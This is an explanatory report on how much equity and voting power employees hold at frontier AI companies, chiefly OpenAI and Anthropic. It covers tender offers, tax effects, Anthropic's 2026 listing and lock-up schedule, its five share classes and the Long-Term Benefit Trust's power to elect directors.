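# Employee shareholders in frontier AI companies: how much power they have and whose side they take

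## What staff own, and why owning is not the same as controlling

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay their staff partly in shares. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. Young American technology companies that are short of cash have long offered shares to new hires. At the AI companies, these holdings have grown very large. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion.

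OpenAI's staff showed their power over the board in November 2023, when most of them signed a letter threatening to leave. The letter helped return Sam Altman as chief executive days after the board had dismissed him. But the company also had power over staff, through exit agreements that put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised it. Those agreements led to a dispute in 2024. Whether staff shareholders (current and former employees who hold shares or share-like units) check management or strengthen it depends first on what they own. Co-founders, who usually hold far more and often run the company, are a separate group.

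### How a private company pays in equity

The oldest form is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. If the share is worth more than that price when the holder buys it, the holder gains the difference. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported, citing the company's filings with the US securities regulator, that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91. Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public at $83, so the average option was worth about $80 that day.

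Larger companies tend to prefer restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to give employees free shares at a later date. An RSU keeps some value as long as the share does, whereas an option is worthless if the share price falls below the option's purchase price.

Both kinds of award vest, which means the employee earns them by staying at the company. A common schedule lasts four years. For example, in a grant of 4,800 options, 1,200 might vest on the first anniversary and 100 each month after that. Someone who leaves after 30 months has 3,000 vested options and loses the other 1,800. The 3,000 are vested equity, part of the pay for work already done, and the leaver ordinarily keeps them.

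Keeping stock options after leaving a company can be expensive. Many companies give departing employees only about three months to buy their shares or lose the option. Buying 3,000 shares at $2.91 each costs $8,730. If the shares are then worth $83 each, American tax law can treat the difference of roughly $240,000 as income for that year, and if the company is private, the former employee may be unable to sell any shares to pay the tax. RSUs raise the same problem, so private companies often deliver the shares only once the employee has stayed long enough and the company has gone public or been sold. An employee can therefore work the full four years and still not own the shares.

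OpenAI used neither form for most of its history. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares to give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors, partly so that it could pay staff in something like equity, as its rivals did. Staff received profit participation units, or PPUs, which were claims on the subsidiary's future profits. OpenAI had no profits to share, with an estimated loss of $9 billion for 2025, so in practice holders made money from PPUs only by selling them to someone else. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced PPUs with ordinary stock.

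Shares in any private company are hard to sell. American securities law restricts the resale of shares that a company has never registered for public sale. The company's contracts usually add further limits, such as requiring its approval of the buyer or giving it the right to buy the shares first. The shares have no daily market price, and a would-be buyer cannot read audited accounts. Staff at private AI companies have therefore sold mostly through tender offers, which are sales that management arranges at a set price and within set limits.

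### Economic rights and voting rights

A share usually carries both economic rights and voting rights, but lawyers can separate them. The economic rights give the holder a claim on the company's value, through a part of any dividend and of the price if someone buys the company. The voting rights give the holder a say in company decisions, above all the choice of directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

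Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each. Staff own 20, the founders 10 and outside investors 70. Staff have 20 percent of the votes and would receive $200 million if a buyer paid $1 billion for the whole company. The company then issues the founders one extra share, which carries 101 votes but no claim on any money. Staff would still receive $200 million from the sale, but they now have only 20 of the 201 votes, or about 10 percent, while the founders have 111, or about 55 percent. Staff and investors together still own 90 percent of the company, but the founders can outvote them even if they all vote the same way.

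Shareholders can also have no control at all, as at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the original nonprofit was in charge. Staff and most investors held interests in a holding company called OpenAI LP, and Microsoft held a non-voting minority stake in the operating company beneath it. The nonprofit directed both through another company that it controlled. Its directors chose their own successors, so neither investors nor staff elected them. OpenAI's rules also barred a majority of the directors from having a financial stake in the business, and excluded those who had one from certain votes where their interests conflicted. Three of the six directors, including Altman, worked at OpenAI, but they served as directors of a charity and did not represent the employees. No shareholder therefore had a vote when the board dismissed Altman. The structure kept people who stood to gain from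 OpenAI's growth out of the decision, as its designers had intended, but it gave the board no way to stop staff from leaving.

### Who owns how much

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Just after the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held 27 percent, the nonprofit (renamed the OpenAI Foundation) held 26 percent, and "employees and other investors" held the remaining 47 percent. Microsoft now holds 23.3 percent, the Foundation 22.5 percent, and employees and other investors 54.2 percent. Most of the shift probably came from selling new shares to investors, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages.

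No figure for OpenAI's staff alone is public. They own at most 54.2 percent of the company, and surely much less, because the group holding that share includes investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, the whole group's stake was worth about $460 billion, which includes the investment funds' holdings as well as the employees'.

The public record is better for Anthropic, but the company has not published a percentage for staff, so it has to be estimated. Fore's $232 billion is a little over 15 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion value at the offer price. The $232 billion looks sound as a total for awards, because 1.8 billion options at a gain of about $80 each, plus the 1.1 billion awards of other kinds that Cameron reported, make about $235 billion. The percentage is less certain. If the $1.5 trillion covers only existing shares,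 the options and promised shares must be added to it, which lowers the staff portion to between 13 and 14 percent. Shares that employees had already bought and kept would raise the percentage, and any awards to co-founders in the filings would lower it. Something near 15 percent is a fair estimate.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Together, that is roughly 9 percent of the company. Press totals often combine their holdings with those of other employees. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) put the combined total at about $433 billion after the first day of trading, under a headline that credited the whole sum to "staff". At that day's closing price of $97.17, the co-founders held about $163 billion of it, well over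 a third.

The widely quoted average of $44 million per employee is also misleading, because it divides the total by the current headcount although former employees hold awards too. Holdings also vary widely. The investment firm Hill, whose estimates both Fore and Cameron cite, put 598 employees other than the founders above $100 million at the offer price, and up to 2,800 above $10 million. On those numbers, about a ninth of the staff hold at least a quarter of the staff's equity, and nearly half the staff hold less than $10 million each. Hill's figures come from a model, and Fore also cites a lower CNBC count of at least 400 people above $100 million. On either estimate, the staff include a few hundred early hires with enormous holdings and several thousand later hires with much smaller stakes, many of which have yet to vest, and the two groups may want different things from management.

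The outside holders complete the picture. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, gives Amazon 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, in both cases without a vote on general matters. Seen next to the power to choose directors, the ownership figures look like this:

| Company | Holder | Share of the company's value | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 22.5% | Appoints every director and can remove them |
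| OpenAI | Microsoft | 23.3% | Appoints none |
| OpenAI | Staff and other investors together | 54.2% | Appoint none |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 9% | Majority of the vote for the other three |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google together | 28% | No general vote |
| Anthropic | Staff | Roughly 15% (estimate) | Minority of the vote for the other three |

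The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic. The co-founders' majority comes from a single special share much like the one in the example above. That share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its disclosure to prospective investors. In both companies, staff have a large claim on the money but cannot fill a board seat by themselves. The richest outside investors are in the same position. Staff are not treated unusually badly, because these companies set out to keep control away from the people with the most to gain financially, although Anthropic's founders are a large exception.

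### Which shares trade on a market

Until the middle of 2026, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were all privately held. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* identifies as the owner of xAI, listed that June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised about $81 billion.

OpenAI has filed to go public but was still private in early December 2026. It filed on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Both filings were confidential, which means the regulator reviews a draft the public cannot see. Such a filing does not commit a company to listing, and Anthropic's own notice described it as an option to go public after the review. Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October and listed less than four weeks later. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September,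 telling an interviewer that OpenAI first had work to do on safety and with governments (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026), and the window has moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The delay holds back information as well as cash, because a public registration statement has to list a company's largest holders and its outstanding staff awards. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders can only guess at how much its employees own.

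Staff cannot sell all their shares as soon as a company lists. Anthropic's lock-up, a period in which existing holders may not sell some or all of their shares, let employees sell at most a tenth of their stock on the first day.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell vested shares on the stock market without waiting for a tender offer, subject to insider-trading rules, because Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years. Their holdings are also less closely tied to AI. The value of a DeepMind researcher's shares depends on Google's advertising business as well as DeepMind's models, whereas an OpenAI employee's wealth depends on one company whose shares are not publicly traded.

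### From ownership to influence

Staff shareholders who cannot choose the board may still influence it in four ways. First, they can vote. They have few votes, but these can matter when other parties are divided. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's documents as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Second, they can make an exit threat, a credible announcement by many staff that they will leave unless the company meets a demand. An AI company is worth much less without its researchers, both to its investors and to the staff who own part of it. Third, they can speak publicly about what they have seen inside the company, which is easier for those who no longer need their salary. Fourth, once they have sold some shares, they can spend the money on charities, political campaigns or a rival firm.

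The company's control over the shares that staff have not yet sold works against all four. While a company is private, it largely decides when sales happen, who may take part and how much each person may sell. An employee with $10 million on paper and no buyer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever makes those decisions, even after resigning.

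## How staff shares are sold, and who sets the terms

Forge, an online marketplace for private shares, only handles trades that the issuing company has explicitly approved, and Anthropic, while still private, warned holders against transferring stock without its consent. Staff have therefore had to wait for tender offers. The news site The Information estimated that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares privately over the five years to June 2026 (cited in Wilson 2026, *AI liquidity*). OpenAI had held at least eight sales, which brought its staff more than $9 billion.

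### A tender offer from start to finish

Two sets of American rules govern tender offers. The shorter set, Regulation 14E, covers all of them, whether or not the company is listed. The stricter set covers only shares registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. It generally requires the buyer to make the offer to every holder of that kind of share, pay everyone the highest price paid to anyone, let holders back out while the offer is open, and buy the same proportion of each holder's offered shares if there are more than it wants. These stricter rules don't apply to a private company's unregistered shares, so its management can choose who sells and how much.

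A sale starts when management proposes one to the board. The board has to agree because only the company can waive its contractual limits on resale. No law obliges a private company to hold a sale, or to repeat one. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, forbids a company to buy back its own shares if doing so would impair its legal capital. A company that has just raised billions from investors will usually pass that test even if it is losing money.

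Management and the main buyer usually take the price from the latest funding round. The rules do not require a fair price, but they forbid false or misleading statements to holders, which in practice pushes companies to provide financial information with the offer. Reports often give two valuations for the same sale, because investors value a company both before and after their new money goes in. The price per share is the same either way. For example, Wilson gives $58 billion for Anthropic's 2025 sale, while The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives $61.5 billion. The difference is the $3.5 billion that investors had put in that March. OpenAI's March 2026 valuations of $730 billion and $852 billion differ for the same reason.

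When outside investors buy staff shares, the company's cash balance doesn't change. When the company buys them, it spends cash and normally cancels the shares, which slightly raises every remaining holder's percentage. OpenAI's $7 billion buyback in August 2026 was worth about 0.8 percent of the company, but it cost nearly as much as the company's estimated loss for 2025. Regulation 14E allows either the company or an outsider to make the offer. If an outsider makes it, the company must tell holders within ten business days whether it recommends the offer, opposes it or takes no position.

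Management then decides who may take part. Anthropic opened its 2025 buyback to current and former staff with at least two years at the company. It required one year for its early 2026 sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Under a two-year rule, an employee may have earned a quarter of a grant after twelve months and still be unable to sell any of it. Private companies can also exclude former staff.

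Those who qualify to sell usually face a cap on how much they can sell. In 2025 Anthropic let each person sell up to 20 percent of their holding, and no more than $2 million, so someone with $50 million in shares could sell only 4 percent. No federal rule sets a minimum cap for private companies or requires them to give everyone the same one.

Holders then have time to decide how many shares to sell. Regulation 14E ordinarily requires an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and for ten more business days after a change in the price or in the amount the buyer wants. Holders usually submit their choice through an online form before the offer closes. The choice can be hard because they may have only part of the relevant information. An engineer may know how the next model is performing but probably does not know whether investors are already discussing a higher price with the chief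 executive.

If holders offer more shares than the buyer wants, the simplest method is to buy the same percentage of each person's offer. A buyer with $600 million to spend on $1 billion of offered stock would buy 60 percent of what each person offered. The stricter rules require something close to this for registered shares. A private company writes its own formula, and could fill small orders first or give current employees priority.

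After the offer closes, Regulation 14E requires the buyer to promptly pay for the shares or return them. When employees sell shares from options they exercise on the same day, American tax law generally treats the gain as pay, and the company withholds part of the tax. Shares that the employee has owned for more than a year usually qualify for the lower rates on long-term capital gains. The law sets the tax rates, but management influenced how much of the sale price the employee keeps when it chose the type of award years earlier.

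### The sales so far

The main sales for which figures have come out are these, with dashes for missing figures.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Total | Buyer | Cap per person | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | OpenAI | $86bn | – | Investors led by Thrive Capital | – | – |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | $157bn | About $1.5bn | SoftBank | – | – |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5bn | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic | 20% of holding, at most $2m | – |
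| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500bn | $6.6bn | Investors including Thrive and SoftBank | $30m | About 600 |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | $350bn before new money | $5–6bn planned | Outside investors | – | – |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $852bn | About $7bn | OpenAI | – | – |

Neither company routinely publishes the results of these sales, so the figures come from a handful of news reports based on unnamed sources. CNBC reported the SoftBank purchase in 2024, and The Information reported Anthropic's 2025 buyback. Bloomberg reported both 2026 sales. Its first story on the Anthropic sale, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), relied on one person familiar with the matter. Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the August buyback, in which OpenAI approached both current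 and former staff.

Reports of a staff share sale often appear before holders have decided whether to sell, so the total reported may be what the buyer was ready to spend rather than what staff sold. The first reports of OpenAI's October 2025 sale put it at about $6 billion. The company later authorised more than $10 billion, and staff sold $6.6 billion.

Anthropic's early 2026 sale probably also fell short of its planned size, because many staff declined to sell. The Information estimated five-year totals of $14 billion for both companies and $9 billion for OpenAI alone, which leaves less than $5 billion for everything else, including Anthropic's 2025 buyback and any sales by early investors. Unless the estimate missed a large amount, Anthropic's staff sold well under the $5 billion to $6 billion that buyers were prepared to buy.

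Staff who kept their shares had seen the price more than double by the listing in November, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued in the meantime. Their decision not to sell shows that staff do not always want cash as soon as they can get it. They may have expected the price to rise or a listing to come soon, or they may have believed in the company's work. The sale figures are not enough to distinguish these motives.

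These sums are unusually large even for start-ups. Staff at private companies sold about $1.7 billion of stock in 2025, according to data Wilson cites from Carta, which keeps share records for such companies. That total presumably covers only part of the market, since OpenAI's staff sold nearly four times as much in October 2025 alone.

The October sale was also uneven. About 75 of the roughly 600 sellers reached the $30 million cap, and together they sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other 525 or so averaged a little over $8 million each. The cap therefore limited a small group of very rich holders. It kept the sale below the authorised $10 billion only if those 75 people wanted to sell several billion dollars more.

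### What a $30 million sale leaves behind

Suppose an employee in California has $50 million of vested equity and sells $30 million of it, the most a cap allows. Assume for simplicity that the shares cost almost nothing and that the top tax rates apply to the whole amount. If the employee has held the shares for more than a year, they owe 20 percent in federal capital gains tax, 3.8 percent in federal tax on investment income and 13.3 percent in California tax, for a total of 37.1 percent. If the gain counts as pay, they owe 37 percent in federal income tax, 2.35 percent in Medicare tax and 13.3 percent in California tax, for a total of 52.65 percent.

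The last column of the table applies the $2 million cap from Anthropic's 2025 buyback to the same employee.

| | $30m cap, long-held shares | $30m cap, taxed as pay | $2m cap, long-held shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | $30m | $30m | $2m |
| Tax | $11.1m | $15.8m | $0.7m |
| Cash received | $18.9m | $14.2m | $1.3m |
| Shares still held | $20m | $20m | $48m |
| Shares as part of cash plus shares | 51% | 58% | 97% |

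After selling the maximum under the higher cap, this employee still has more than half of their wealth, on paper, in the company. Selling the remaining $20 million would bring in only about $12.6 million after tax at capital gains rates, and less if the share price fell. The employee may also have unvested equity, which they would lose by resigning.

The cash is still enough to live on for life. At a cautious return of 3 percent, $18.9 million yields about $570,000 a year before tax. Under the $2 million cap, the same person could buy a modest house in San Francisco but would still need a salary. The size of the cap, which management sets, therefore affects how easily the company's richest employees can afford to leave.

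### Staying private, and waiting for the next sale

Regular share sales make it easier for a company to put off listing. Staff who cannot sell their vested shares may owe tax on money they have never received, and stock options eventually expire. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, told The Information that a company with many fully vested employees starts to "feel a lot of pressure" to let them sell. Without a sale, some would push for a listing or move to a listed rival such as Google or Meta. The payments company Stripe dealt with the same problem in 2023 by raising $6.5 billion from investors, largely to let staff sell and to pay the taxes due on their awards.

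Control over resale also helps a company avoid the disclosures required of listed companies. American law generally requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to register its shares and publish regular accounts once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the wealth or other tests for experienced investors. The count excludes people who received their shares as pay but includes outsiders who buy from them. A sale to a few large funds therefore adds only a few holders, while free resale could add thousands. An earlier limit of 500 holders helped push Google and Facebook to go public.

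Ken Smythe, whose firm Next Round Capital trades private shares, called tender offers "just a release valve" in the same report by The Information, because AI companies need to list to pay for computing. Anthropic fits his description, since it held two staff sales and still went public. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the offering before fees, after the banks exercised their option to buy extra shares. OpenAI's $7 billion buyback came weeks before Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. No public evidence links the two decisions, but employees who have just had a chance to sell have less reason to complain about a delay.

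Employees still have reason to stay on good terms with management after a sale. OpenAI held at least eight sales in about five years, but it was never obliged to hold another. The employee in the example still has $20 million in shares to sell and doesn't know the date, price or cap of the next sale. That is a reason not to criticize the company publicly, even if management makes no threats. The incentive is weaker if staff believe that management will treat everyone alike. Most of the reported sales were open to former employees, but that doesn't oblige the company to treat people equally in the next one.

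The opposite view is that the same sales make staff more independent. An employee with no savings and $50 million in unsold shares cannot risk losing the salary or the company's goodwill, but can risk losing both after a sale puts $18.9 million in the bank. The first few million dollars change a person's life far more than the next twenty million, so a sale can remove most of the fear while leaving the employee with most of the shares. A company that wanted its staff to be as dependent as possible would hold no sales.

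Each argument is right about different people. At OpenAI, the case for independence is strong for those who sold several million dollars or more in October 2025, and much weaker for recent hires who did not qualify to sell. Under Anthropic's 2025 cap, probably very few people could sell enough to stop needing a salary, however large their holdings. A later sale could raise the cap, so employees' dependence on the company varies from one offer to the next. Many of the Anthropic staff who declined to sell in 2026 chose to keep their fortunes tied to the company, though no cap forced them to.

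### From tender offers to a lock-up

When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, a timetable for selling shares replaced occasional invitations to sell. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering, with longer lock-ups than usual. According to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, lock-ups normally last 180 days, and neither SpaceX nor the chipmaker Cerebras had let existing holders sell in its listing that year.

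The co-founders were the only existing shareholders who sold in Anthropic's offering. The company's closing statement lists 23,648,646 shares from "selling stockholders". Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reported that each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to that total. They received $83 a share, a price fixed before trading opened, which came to about $280 million each before fees and tax.

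Other staff had to sell on the market, where the price could move against them. The November amendment to Anthropic's filing let non-founder directors and officers, consultants, and current and former employees sell from the first trading day, up to 10 percent of the group's locked-up securities and subject to other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the figures in the final prospectus:

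| Earliest sale date | Shares released | Whose shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million | Staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | Locked-up Class A and Class N shares |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million | The same |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million | The same |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million | The same |
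| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | Not broken down |
| About every two weeks after each later set of results | The rest, over about a year | Not broken down |

Class A is the ordinary voting stock, and Class N is non-voting stock held mainly by business partners. The later releases therefore include outside investors' shares, so the totals do not show how many shares belong to staff. If 315 million is a tenth of the first group's locked-up securities, the group holds about 3.15 billion. As expected, that is slightly more than the 2.9 billion staff options and other awards that Cameron counted, because the group's total also includes shares people already own and the holdings of consultants and directors.

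Anthropic's staff could sell much more than in any tender offer. They and the other eligible holders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $30.6 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That is more than twice the estimated private sales at Anthropic and OpenAI over five years. It is not known how much staff sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, so staff and the other eligible holders supplied at most a little over a third of the trading.

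### What a market price changes

A listing takes away management's power to choose the buyer and the price. Once their shares are out of lock-up, staff can sell through a broker without waiting for the board to arrange a sale. The stricter tender offer rules now also apply, so if Anthropic bought back Class A shares through a tender offer, it would generally have to let every Class A holder take part on equal terms. It could no longer limit the offer to employees with a year's service or cap each person's sale at $2 million.

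The lock-up is still a contract, and no law requires a company to have one. Existing holders typically agree to it separately with the banks running the listing and with the company, and the agreement with the company is called a market standoff. The banks can often release shares early. But management has much less room to reward or punish individuals when the schedule is in a public prospectus than when it designs each sale itself.

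Insider-trading law also bars staff from trading on important information that the public does not have. Listed companies usually forbid employees to trade in the weeks before financial results, and can do so at other times when something important is about to happen. Employees can still sell during many of these periods if they wrote a selling plan in advance, while holding no such information. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, an employee who is not a director or senior officer must generally wait at least 30 days after adopting the plan before the first sale. At an AI lab, these rules matter for researchers who know that a new model has failed a safety test or solved a famous problem.

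Staff now bear the risk of daily changes in the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. They closed at $88.30 the next day and had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November, below the offering price. An employee with 100,000 shares who could sell 10,000 on the first day would have received about $972,000 before tax at that day's closing price. The other 90,000 would have lost nearly $1.4 million in value over the next three trading days, while the lock-up prevented the employee from selling them. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported in November that the share price also fell sharply at Cerebras, which had listed about six months before Anthropic, and that staff who kept their shares lost money.

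Staff may therefore become more protective of the share price even as they rely less on management's permission to sell. The largest release on Anthropic's published schedule, about 1.7 billion shares, comes just after the results for 2026. Employees who plan to sell at that point have a reason to hope for strong sales figures and no bad news in the weeks before. If a colleague publishes a warning about the company's safety practices during those weeks and the price falls, thousands of other employees can immediately see how much money it has cost them.

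## What staff shareholders can vote on

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot fill a board seat by themselves, but they may have votes on other matters. The most important of these votes probably come with Class E stock, which Anthropic issues only to employees other than its co-founders. This stock may give them a say over the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### OpenAI's staff stock

OpenAI's profit participation units (PPUs) gave staff no vote on directors, and the stock that replaced them in the October 2025 restructuring doesn't either. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board, and the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. A stock market listing would not change the Foundation's power unless OpenAI also changed its charter.

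Staff may have a vote on other matters. OpenAI is now a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law normally gives stockholders a vote on mergers, the sale of nearly all the company's assets and most changes to its charter. However, a company can issue stock with fewer votes or none.

Staff did gain one new legal right, which is to sue directors, as shareholders in a public benefit corporation, for failing to balance the company's public purpose against profit. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the stock, which is about $17 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so many individual Anthropic employees could qualify once they own shares rather than options. Winning would be hard because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person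 would have approved it.

### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic's new charter created five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describe them as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Minority of the vote for three |
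| E | Employees other than co-founders | None | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Majority of the vote for three |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Its own directors | Elects four |

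The general vote covers the three directors, shareholder proposals and most other matters. The trust's power to elect four directors is separate. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it makes no sense to add the trust's power to the founders' 50.1 percent as if they were parts of one vote.

The founders' 50.1 percent does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and issuing more shares does not dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98 percent and keep their say over the Class F share. Without Class F they would have little control. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent, one of the smallest in recent decades for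 a founder still running the company when it goes public. Amodei also votes shares owned by two charities, which cannot revoke his proxies, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### How the trust chooses four directors

The trust can remove the four directors it elects, so neither the founders nor the staff can vote them out at an ordinary shareholder meeting. Anthropic's original plan was for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board now has seven seats, and Zinner notes that one of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval.

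Staff do not elect the trustees. A majority of the existing trustees appoints each new one to a one-year term, which they can renew without limit. The four trustees in office at the listing were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth position was vacant.

The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A founder therefore learns in advance who the next trustee will be, but the notice requirement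 does not give her a veto.

Accounts of the trust's other powers seem to conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI cites Anthropic's statement that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that, before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The warning was presumably meant to give the trust's directors time to block those actions.

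The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. In early October 2026, one of its four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

### What an ordinary staff vote weighs

Staff who own Class A shares can vote for the other three directors. If staff hold a fraction *s* of all Class A votes, their weight in the general vote is 0.499 × *s*.

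Options and promised shares carry no vote until they become actual shares, so *s* is much smaller than the staff's part of the company's value. Anthropic had roughly 18 billion shares after the offering, about a third of them Class N and the other 12 billion or so Class A. Subtracting the 2.9 billion staff awards from the 3.15 billion locked-up securities leaves about 250 million shares that staff, consultants and non-founder directors already owned. This figure could be well off, because it is the difference between two much larger numbers, one of them an estimate.

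The table uses these figures and assumes that every award becomes a Class A share and that nobody sells. Both assumptions probably overstate the staff's later voting power, because companies often withhold some shares to pay tax, and a buyer gets the vote along with the share.

| Shares that staff own | *s* | Weight in the general vote | Weight if the founders deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 million already owned | 2% | 1% | 2% |
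| The same, plus 1.1 billion promised shares and other non-option awards | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| The same, plus 1.8 billion shares from options | 21% | 10.5% | 21% |

Even these small weights overstate the staff's power. As long as the founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, they win with 50.1 percent of the vote, even if every Class A holder votes against them. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

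One exception is a charter change that would harm one class of shareholders in particular, because Delaware law gives that class its own vote. If Class A voted on such a change, the Class F share would not count and staff would have the full weight *s*. Staff votes could also matter if the founders had a personal interest in a deal, because Delaware law then encourages the company to seek approval from shareholders who have no conflict of interest.

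Staff may also lose voting power as business partners sell their stakes, because Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake this way, Class A would gain about 2.6 billion votes, and staff with 10 percent of the Class A vote would drop to a little over 8 percent.

### When the founders disagree or leave

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, a proposal backed by 60 percent of Class A votes also receives 60 percent of the Class F votes, and so 60 percent of the total. The Class F share then has no effect on the result, and the staff's weight rises from 0.499 × *s* to *s*.

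If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side has at least four votes, so a deadlock is unlikely at first. A deadlock could happen if someone abstained, if the founders split among several candidates for a seat, or if one founder left and the other six divided evenly.

Even then, if staff held 21 percent of Class A and voted together, they would need about 37 percent of the other Class A votes to win. With 2 percent, they would need 49 percent of the other votes, so they could change the result only in a very close vote.

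The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then choose the three general directors alone, and staff would permanently have the weight *s*. But the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. If the three general seats fell in different groups, shareholders could fill only one a year, and the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. That seems right about the formal power to choose the board, since no other group would be guaranteed a majority.

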